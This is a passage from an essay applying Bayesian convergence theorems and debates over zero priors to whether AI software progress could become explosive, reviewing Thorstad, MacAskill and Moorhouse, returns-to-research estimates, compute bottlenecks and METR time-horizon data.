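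Economists use the same limit to study reputations. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson's *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013), customers give a small probability to a firm always making a high effort. They order a customized product only if they think the probability of high effort is above one half. Suppose the firm does always make a high effort, and customers see this afterwards. Each time they give high effort a probability of one half or less, they lose at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If their initial probability that the firm always makes a high effort is one in a million, this can happen at most 19 times, because a twentieth time would take their total loss above the limit of 13.8 nats. If customers instead see a signal that is right two thirds of the time, each such forecast adds at least 0.057 nats to their loss on average, and the expected number of these forecasts can be as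 high as 244. Mailath and Samuelson note that a sufficiently patient firm does not mind the delay.

To apply this to Ben's forecasts in general, we need the expected extra loss from a single forecast, which statisticians call relative entropy. By the chain rule, the expected losses from successive forecasts add up to the expected loss for the whole record, so in an explosive world their sum is also at most ln(1/ε). Pinsker's inequality relates each of them to total variation distance:

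expected extra loss ≥ 2 × (total variation distance)²

A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 therefore adds at least 0.02 nats to the expected log loss, and one that is off by more than 0.5 adds at least 0.5 nats. With a prior of one in a million, the expected number of next-step forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 13.8/0.02 ≈ 691, and the expected number off by more than 0.5 is at most 13.8/0.5 ≈ 28. Sorin's "grain of truth" result provides this kind of fixed limit.

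The running example stays far below these limits. In a typical run with errors of 0.3, eleven of Ben's forecasts are off by more than 0.1, from the third doubling to the thirteenth, and six are off by more than 0.5, from the seventh to the twelfth. The limits are higher because they also cover worlds in which the hypotheses differ just enough to make Ben's forecasts wrong at every step, while he learns little from each result.

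Ben could still be unlucky and exceed the expected number, but Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reports a stronger result that makes large excesses very unlikely. The sum of the squared Hellinger distances between Ben's forecasts and the true ones exceeds ln(1/ε) by more than c with probability at most e^(−c/2). With c = 10, this implies a more than 99% chance that at most 95 of Ben's forecasts are ever off by more than 0.5.

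The limit on expected losses assumes that X is exactly right. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if the true process only resembles X, the limit rises by the expected loss from forecasting with X instead of the truth. Suppose the true β is 0.12 and Ben's explosive hypothesis has β = 0.1. Over twenty doublings, this adds 2.6 nats to the limit, so even an inaccurate explosive hypothesis can protect him for a long time. If he has no hypothesis close to the truth, his forecasts can stay wrong while the posterior settles on the least bad model, according to QuantEcon's lecture.

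### Spreading ε over many exponents

Ben is unlikely to know how strong explosive feedback would be. If he divides his one-in-a-million prior equally among twenty values of β, each gets one in twenty million, and the limit for each rises by ln 20 = 3.0 nats. With a continuous range of values, no single β has a positive probability, so Hutter replaces the exact value with the neighborhood of values that Ben cannot yet distinguish from it using the data. As measurements accumulate, this neighborhood shrinks and contains less of Ben's prior probability, so his possible loss keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

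Suppose Ben spreads his one in a million evenly over all β from 0 to 0.5, and the true value is 0.1. Thirteen doublings determine β to within about 0.017, and by Hutter's formula, Ben has lost at most about 2.5 nats of evidence by not knowing it in advance. He still reaches even odds after thirteen doublings. If he starts at 1%, he needs ten instead of nine, and if he starts at one in a trillion, he still needs sixteen. After that, the loss grows by about one nat each time the number of doublings doubles. The loss has no upper limit, which is why a continuous prior gives only weak merging, but it is small over any number of doublings that could really happen. Ben loses far more by failing to consider rival explanations carefully than by spreading his prior over β.

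### From forecasts to decisions

Hutter also derives a limit on losses from decisions from the limit on forecasting loss. Suppose Ben makes a series of decisions, each with a loss of at most 1, and always chooses what looks best by his current probabilities. The square root of his expected total loss exceeds that of someone who knows X by at most √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 5.3 for a prior of one in a million. If the person who knows X would lose nothing, Ben's expected loss is at most about 28. If that person's expected loss is 100, Ben's is at most about 233. A prior of one in a million therefore does Ben little harm over thousands of similar decisions.

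Decisions are less evenly spread over time in an explosion. In the running example, Ben's six worst forecasts all fall between the middle of the fourth year and the middle of the sixth, while software grows from 64 times its starting level to about 4,000 times. The limit is little help if the most important choice falls in that period.

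## Whether a zero or near-zero prior can be justified

If feedback is explosive, a prior of one in a million delays Ben's belief in it by some years, and a prior of zero keeps him from ever believing it. Some arguments about whether he may hold such a prior apply to any subject, while others are specific to research and growth.

### Cromwell's rule and regularity

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to give probability zero only to what is logically impossible and probability one only to what is logically certain. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the general assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving about one chance in a million even for the moon's being made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese could not change one's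 mind. The near-zero Ben likewise gives explosive feedback a tiny but nonzero probability.

Philosophers call the same requirement regularity. Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 with an argument about bets. The dogmatic Ben gives X a probability of zero, so he expects a promise to pay a million dollars if X is true to cost him nothing, and he should be willing to give it away. He could then lose a million dollars and could not gain anything. If his prior were one in a million, he would want at least a dollar for the promise. David Lewis's 1980 argument was instead about learning. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so someone who starts there cannot learn from evidence that X is true. Brian Skyrms, who also defended regularity, proposed infinitesimal probabilities for cases with infinitely many possibilities. These are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive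 number.

Ben needs some such device because ordinary numbers let him give positive probability to only countably many values of β. But Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that regularity fails even with infinitesimals. An endless run of heads from the first toss of a fair coin is half as probable as an endless run from the second toss onwards. Yet the two should be equally probable, since both are endless runs of heads in a series of fair tosses. Their probability must therefore be zero, the only number equal to half of itself.

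An infinitesimal prior would not help Ben anyway. His measurements are noisy, so every record has a finite Bayes factor, and an infinitesimal multiplied by a finite number is still infinitesimal. His prior would satisfy regularity, but evidence would move him no more than it would if his prior were zero.

A weaker requirement, full support, works better. A prior has full support if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood, however small, of every hypothesis (Belot 2013, *Bayesian Orgulity*). David Freedman proved in 1963 that for repeated trials with finitely many possible outcomes, such as coin tosses, a person with such a prior will almost certainly converge on the true chances, even if the prior gave their exact values probability zero. The same holds for β in the running example. Ben can safely give zero to β = 0.1 exactly, provided that he gives positive probability to the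 range from 0.09 to 0.11 and to every narrower range around 0.1. Theorems about unavoidable zeros do not justify the dogmatic Ben's prior, which gives zero to every range of positive values.

Full support is not always enough. Freedman showed that if each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, then for any two hypotheses there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but leads its holder to the second when the first is true. According to Belot, statisticians expect full support to suffice when a few unknown numbers describe all the hypotheses, but not when the list of unknowns is infinite. Ben is safe if he accepts the growth law and spreads his prior over β, but he needs to choose his prior more carefully if he wants to allow for any pattern of progress.

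### Whether a community can share a zero

If John Earman is right that decisions about what to rule out help to define a scientific community, Ben could also say that his profession has ruled out explosive feedback.

In the actual dispute, neither side treats the other's view as impossible. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that claims of explosive AI feedback deserve low credence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), gives a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would make AI progress accelerate. Both works cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how ideas become harder to find, and accept its main finding. By Earman's criterion, the two sides could belong to one community, although their probabilities are far apart.

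The criterion would exclude only the dogmatic Ben, and his colleagues could not tell him from the near-zero Ben until the evidence was very strong. A zero prior would also be no better founded if everyone shared it. If everyone in a field gave X zero probability, their forecasts would merge with one another's but would not converge on the truth if an explosion occurred.

### Certainty of one's own success

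Convergence theorems can make the choice of prior look unimportant, since data should eventually correct a bad one. Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the theorems prove only that Bayesians are certain they will eventually succeed. Belot goes further and argues that Bayesian theory requires people to be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

Suppose we write 1 whenever a measured doubling takes less time than the last and 0 otherwise, and ask whether the 1s will eventually stop for good. Every finite record is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any record, some continuation would bring the probability of "yes" to at least a half and another would bring it below a half. Someone who controlled the data could keep an open-minded observer changing sides forever by alternating between the two kinds of continuation.

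This failure is typical in a topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding finite blocks of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. For an open-minded prior, the sequences on which the observer settles on the right answer form a meagre set, yet the observer gives this set probability 1. Changing the prior to handle the sequences it fails on makes it fail on others, because every prior fails on infinitely many sequences.

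Ann and both versions of Ben are all certain that their own forecasts will become accurate, so this certainty cannot be a reason to prefer one prior to another. Skyrms replied to similar worries that it makes no sense for Bayesians to ask why the truth should not lie in a set of probability zero, since the probabilities are their own and they already believe that it does not. This reply defends coherence, but it applies to the dogmatic Ben as well as to Ann.

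Topological typicality has odd consequences, however. The sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, because the second player can always add enough heads or tails to push the share away from a half. By this standard, a fair coin nearly always produces an atypical sequence. Simon Huttegger concluded that topology and probability are separate subjects and that neither should constrain the other.

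Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that answering the charge of arrogance requires only that people be allowed, in some circumstances, to doubt that they will reach the truth, and does not require anyone to avoid giving meagre sets probability 1. They compare this to Bruno de Finetti's lottery with one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti claimed only that a reasonable person may think such a lottery fair, not that everyone must. Countable additivity rules out a fair lottery of this kind, because equal probabilities for infinitely many tickets cannot add up to one.

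The remedy in both cases is to drop countable additivity. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, shows that a Bayesian who does so may be less than certain of converging to the truth. In the earlier example of coin tosses that might stop on an unspecified date, Ben knows in advance that he will never learn the answer. Critics objected that the Bayesian in Elga's example was humble about only one event, and Nielsen and Stewart extended the approach in reply. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that these opinions are deceptive and that calling them modest is at least problematic. None of this helps someone with a zero prior, because dropping countable additivity lets Ben doubt that he will learn the truth without giving him a way to learn it.

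How far the problem extends depends on the question. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando sorts questions by how a record could settle them and assumes a prior that gives every finite record positive probability. If a fixed amount of data settles the question, as with "Does the thirtieth measured doubling take less than a month?", the observer reaches the truth on every sequence. If a finite record could confirm the claim but never refute it, as with "Will any measured doubling ever take less than a day?", the observer reaches the truth on all sequences outside some meagre set. Whether the 1s will eventually stop is a question one level more complex. At that level and above, for any computable prior of this kind, there are questions on which the observer reaches the truth only on a meagre set of sequences.

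Most questions that matter to planners are of the simplest kind, and on these the dogmatic Ben passes the test, because measurement noise makes every finite record possible under his prior. Passing is easy, though, because he will learn the truth about the thirtieth doubling by observing it. Zaffora Blando also points out that no prior can be open-minded about every event, so Ben needs reasons specific to explosive feedback to rule it out.

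### The case for a small prior

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. This is the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than the average human's, causing a radical break in human history. Feedback could be explosive for ten doublings without causing such a break, so a low probability for the singularity hypothesis does not justify an equally low probability for X.

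Thorstad's first argument, about the burden of proof, is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low prior probability. Bayes' rule implies that such claims need strong evidence, but it doesn't explain why the prior for explosive AI feedback should be low. Thorstad bases the low prior partly on the history of growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

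The example supports doubt about extrapolation, but not a zero prior. According to the economic models he cites, population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, so growth of this shape can occur for a time. But population doubled only 1.3 times between 1900 and 1975, rising from 1.6 billion to 4 billion.

Thorstad spends much of the paper criticising arguments for the hypothesis. David Chalmers, for instance, argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns will hold up through a long series of improvements. The reply is fair, but refuting an argument for a claim only returns the claim's probability to what it was before the argument,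 so it gives Ben no reason to go lower.

Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns, comparing it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, took ever more researchers and money, as semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Employing machines as researchers doesn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

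MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and build it into their model. They also concede that most technologies give researchers only a one-off boost. For example, the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 helped its makers design better photocopiers, but the feedback died out almost at once. But they think r, the returns to research, has generally been above 1 in several kinds of software.

Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement, but the research workforce also compounds over those rounds. Under the growth law with λ = 0.2 and b = 0.1, twenty doublings of software make ideas four times harder to find, but the larger workforce contributes sixteen times as much, so growth is four times faster. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if b exceeds λ, either from the start or later.

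**Bottlenecks.** If nine tenths of a process can go faster and one tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from Philippe Aghion and colleagues and adds that building factories and power plants will remain slow. The effect on the running example depends on how much of the work cannot go faster. The next table shows this effect if the rest speeds up as it would under X.

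| Share of work that cannot speed up | Doubling time at the start, in months | After 10 doublings | After 20 | After 30 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 8 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

A fixed share of 10% rules out endless acceleration but hardly affects the first ten doublings, while a fixed share of 90% leaves almost no acceleration. The argument is therefore strong only if the fixed share is large, and Thorstad doesn't estimate it.

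MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant research labour would find ways around many bottlenecks. AI systems could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the experiments that remain. They also say that fast fields can raise the average rate of progress even if other fields stand still. This last point supports their case for rapid progress across all technology much more than it supports the case for explosive feedback, because faster progress in mathematics would not help an AI laboratory that is waiting for chips to test its ideas.

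**Physical limits.** Transistors were only about ten atoms across when Thorstad wrote, and heat and the cost of new factories also slow hardware growth. X concerns software, which can improve without new hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does, and they expect the ultimate limit to lie well beyond human efficiency. Closing the gap with humans would take about 17 doublings. If growth is explosive throughout, the starting rate is known and the errors are 0.3, a Ben who starts at one in a million can expect to reach even odds after only 13.

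The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

These comparisons depend on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. He also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance with consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, although an S-curve fits them too. But Ann and Ben disagree about doublings of software efficiency, which need not double intelligence.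 The argument counts against explosive feedback only if more efficient software adds little to the research that AI systems do.

Change could be fast even without explosive feedback. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, there is no accelerating software loop and the computing power for training stops growing. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human research effort. By their model, that would be enough for more than three hundred years of technological progress at today's rate, before allowing for delays from physical experiments.

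### From small to one in a million, and to zero

Thorstad says that his reasons do not show that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible, and he gives no figure for his low credence. This leaves open what it would take to get from his arguments to a figure like Ben's.

Suppose Ben thinks that diminishing returns, bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak effect of computing power each have an 80% chance of preventing explosive feedback, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. To reach one in a million, he would have to be about 97% sure of each. But the four are not independent. Thorstad himself allows that the growing difficulty of further improvements might explain why exponential growth in computing power brings linear gains. If either all four obstacles prevented explosive feedback or none did, the chance that none did would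 be 20%.

Ben's reasoning might also contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the probability itself. If Ben would give X a 10% probability if his argument were unsound, then even a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is unsound raises his overall probability to about one in 10,000. To stay near one in a million, he has to put that chance at no more than about one in 100,000, and few people can claim that much confidence in an argument about the future of research.

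Explosive feedback covers every β above zero, and the knife-edge case is Ben's own E, so he also cannot defend his small prior by saying that explosive feedback is one peculiar possibility among very many. A skeptic who accepts the argument from diminishing returns should put most of the probability on values of β below zero and some on small positive values.

Only impossibility could justify a zero prior. Taken literally, X deserves a zero because its doublings never end, which is impossible. But this argument doesn't apply to versions of X that stop at a physical limit. For those, Ben can use the case for skepticism to justify a small probability, but not zero.

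### Leaving a zero prior

A person who gives a claim zero probability can still change their mind, although not by Bayes' rule. The usual objection is that this is incoherent, and Lewis devised a bet to show it. Suppose Ben gives X zero probability now but would switch to 50% if he saw a certain very explosive record, which he thinks has a one in a million chance of appearing. A bookmaker who knows this asks him for a free ticket that pays 100 dollars if the record appears and X is true. Ben hands it over because he considers it worthless. If the record appears, he buys the ticket back for 50 dollars. He can lose and cannot gain, and the bookmaker can make his loss certain with a further bet on the record itself.

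The certain loss is 50 dollars times one in a million, or a two-hundredth of a cent. Ben is therefore incoherent, but by his own probabilities this costs him very little. If an explosion happens, keeping his probability at zero could cost him far more.

#### Noticing a new hypothesis

Ben may assign explosive feedback zero probability only because he never thought of it. In that case he has made no judgement about it, and no bookmaker can exploit a change of mind that nobody could foresee. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people who become aware of a new possibility should keep the same relative odds among the old ones. Their rule does not determine how much probability the new one should get.

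Ben may let the data influence his choice of this number and then count the same data again. Suppose he thinks of X after ten doublings that supply 7.6 nats of evidence for it. If he decides that he would have given it 1% at the start, he should now give it about 95%. If the short doublings have already persuaded him to say 50%, and he then updates on the same evidence, he ends at 99.95% without having learned anything new. To avoid this, he has to estimate what he would have thought before he saw the record, which is hard to do honestly.

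#### Reserving probability for something else

Shimony suggested that scientists always keep some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet proposed. Suppose Ben gives E 99% and "something else" 1%. When Ann explains X to him, he can transfer a hundredth of that 1% to X, which then starts at one in 10,000. The expected evidence brings him to even odds after eleven doublings.

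This option departs least from coherence, because Ben's prior was never quite zero, but he must have reserved some probability for the catch-all hypothesis in advance. He also cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how much that probability should grow until he names a specific alternative, because nobody can calculate how probable ten short doublings are if the truth is something unspecified.

#### Checking the model

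Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians test their models as well as updating within them. They simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the real data look similar. If not, they revise the model, including its prior. In their view, a zero in the prior is a testable assumption that can fail like any other part of the model.

The dogmatic Ben could do this by simulating records under E and comparing how steeply doubling times fall in them and in the observed record. With errors of 0.3 and a known starting rate, an explosive record with the expected slope is steeper after nine doublings than all but about one in 2,000 simulations. He would then abandon E if his rule is to drop a model when fewer than one simulation in 1,000 looks as extreme as the data. At the same point, the near-zero Ben, who follows Bayes' rule and doesn't check his model,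 gives X only about 0.02%, so the dogmatic Ben can change his view sooner.

This speed brings more false alarms. If E is true, a single check at this threshold wrongly rejects it once in a thousand times, and checks after every doubling will do so more often. He also can't learn from a failed check what to believe instead, because a single jump in the rate of progress might explain the record as well as X does. When he builds the new model, he again chooses its prior using data he has already seen. He has then stopped updating by Bayes' rule, so the merging theorems no longer describe him.

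#### Revising what counts as settled

Isaac Levi distinguished between a person's probabilities and the claims the person takes as settled. The settled claims determine which hypotheses are serious possibilities, and only those receive positive probability. On this view, Ben assigns X zero probability because he treats the absence of explosive feedback as settled. Levi held that being certain of a claim does not commit a person to keeping it forever. Ben can therefore stop treating the absence of explosive feedback as settled, which would make X a serious possibility again.

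It is difficult for someone who is certain of a claim to justify giving it up. While Ben is certain of E, he sees no risk of error in keeping it and a loss of information in dropping it. Levi allowed people to drop a settled claim to give a promising rival a fair hearing. Ben could have such a reason, without first believing that X might be true, if X explained the short doublings simply while E required an ever longer run of measurement errors.

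Levi's proposal also requires Ben to say what probabilities he would have if he treated less as settled. If he would give X a probability of one in a million, and he then takes the whole record into account, he ends up with the same probability as the Ben who started with a near-zero prior. His probabilities are coherent before and after the change, and only the change itself breaks Bayes' rule.

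## What measurements of AI research and progress show

Whatever prior Ben can justify, he still has to update it on the record of AI progress so far. Few studies report how strongly their data favor explosive feedback over the alternatives. Most estimate a quantity or fit a curve, so we have to work out a rough Bayes factor from their published figures.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When research input grows at a steady rate, dividing software's growth rate by research input's growth rate gives an estimate of r. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli does this for recent language models. He measures software progress mainly by the fall in the computation a model needs to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency gives a 2.5-fold improvement per year. The number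 of staff at leading AI companies, his measure of research input, grew about 2.4-fold per year. The ratio of the two logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r for computer chess at 0.83. Eth and Davidson compared doubling times in several fields of software with the growth of research input and got a range of 1 to 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden, has a central value of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill published two more estimates that year.

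| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
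| Tadepalli, 2026 | language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, the threshold for accelerating growth, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates are also not independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

To compare X with E, we need to know which r each implies. Since β = λ − b and r = λ/b,

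β = λ(1 − 1/r)

E has β = 0, so r = 1. X has β = 0.1, which requires r = 1.11 if λ = 1 and r = 2 if λ = 0.2. If we treat Tadepalli's interval as ordinary measurement error on a logarithmic scale, his estimate is between 0.4 and 1.0 times as probable under X as under E, depending on λ. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models favors X most, with a Bayes factor between 2 and 13. Even a factor of 13 would raise Ben's probability for X only from one in a million to one in 77,000.

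The higher estimates may also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that these estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains credited to research may have required the extra chips. Most estimates also measure how efficiently models train, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

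Tadepalli's model adds a requirement that r alone doesn't capture. He divides research into many tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks that AI can already perform, and greater capability adds to those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both. For capability, Tadepalli estimates 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans.

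Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing which inputs to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

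### Whether researchers can replace chips

In all these estimates of r, the input to research is researchers or their automated equivalents. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, a huge number of automated researchers may have to wait to run theirs.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labor, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra labor without extra computing power adds nothing. The table shows how much research output grows when labor increases and computing power doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

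| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If σ is below 1 and stays there, a software explosion on fixed hardware must eventually stall, however high r is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, was the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. In the baseline model, computing power and labor are strong substitutes, so an explosion could proceed without more chips. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, which means that a larger stock of chips may not allow more of them. Its estimate of σ is near zero. The data on research computing and wages are too limited to show which model is right, so the paper gives Ben no reason to revise his opinion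 in either direction.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses annual growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for research labor and 1.3 for research computing. Counting labor alone gives r = 1.1/0.85 = 1.3. If σ = 1 and computing power contributes two thirds of research input and labor one third, the input grows at 1.15 per year and r falls to 0.96. If the number of chips is also fixed, only the labor third can respond to better software, which divides the effective returns by three, to about 0.32. On these assumptions, growth would accelerate only if r exceeded 3, and every central value in the table of estimates is well below that.

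Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might get around the bottleneck by extrapolating better from small experiments, running experiments more efficiently with better software, switching to methods that need less computing power, or finding improvements that need no experiments. They caution that economists have tested production models of this kind only against growth of a few percent per year. Cunningham and colleagues add that chips could become scarce for running and training models as well as for experiments. The proposed remedy is to measure directly how research progress responds to computing power, for example by giving research teams computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes.

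### Trends in what AI systems can do

A second way to look for explosive feedback is to check whether progress is already speeding up, and on METR's tests it is. According to METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

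Taken at face value, a fall from 185 to 135 days within a little over two doublings corresponds to a β of about 0.2. But a single step from one rate to the other also fits both numbers exactly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is weaker evidence against X than it may appear. In the simplest hyperbola, the level is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so β is 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A curve with β = 0.1 bends far more gently and would look much like an exponential over those years.

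Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, fitting eight curves to each of four measures of progress. The measures were METR's time horizon, Epoch's own capabilities index (which puts many tests on one scale), a mathematics measure and a set of machine-learning puzzles. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. The smallest training sets contained only four or five points.

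On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the puzzles, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI's comparison therefore favors acceleration over steady growth, but it slightly favors a break in the trend over a curve that keeps steepening. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI concludes that the data are insufficient to determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves follows the growth law exactly, although the quadratic resembles it over the first few doublings.

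Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for only 46% of the rise in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Steady growth in computing power would raise the whole trend, so it cannot by itself explain why the trend accelerated. A change in how companies use their computing power could explain it. Epoch notes that reasoning models arrived at the same time as much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and of computing power while a model works on its answer. Companies can expand both quickly from a low base, but they can't keep up that pace forever.

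Part of the acceleration might also come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. The leading models thus crossed the easier range during the same period in which doubling times fell.

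The latest measurements are the least precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a standard error of nearly one doubling. The model could do most of the tasks in the test, so few were left to measure how much it improved on its predecessor. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

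In November 2026, METR published an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and considered none of the results useful.

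Suppose, though, that time horizons tracked software quality perfectly. At 131 days per doubling, they would have doubled about eight times between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. With errors of 0.3 and an unknown starting rate, eight doublings provide an average of 1.1 nats of evidence for X if X is true, which is a Bayes factor of three. They provide less when the rival hypothesis allows for a break in the trend.

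Internal company data suggest that the tests exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own tasks. For tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If feedback depends on real research, these internal figures matter more than test scores, but they cover too short a period to show the shape of the trend.

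### A doubled pace at one company

The strongest sign of a recent change comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio is 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

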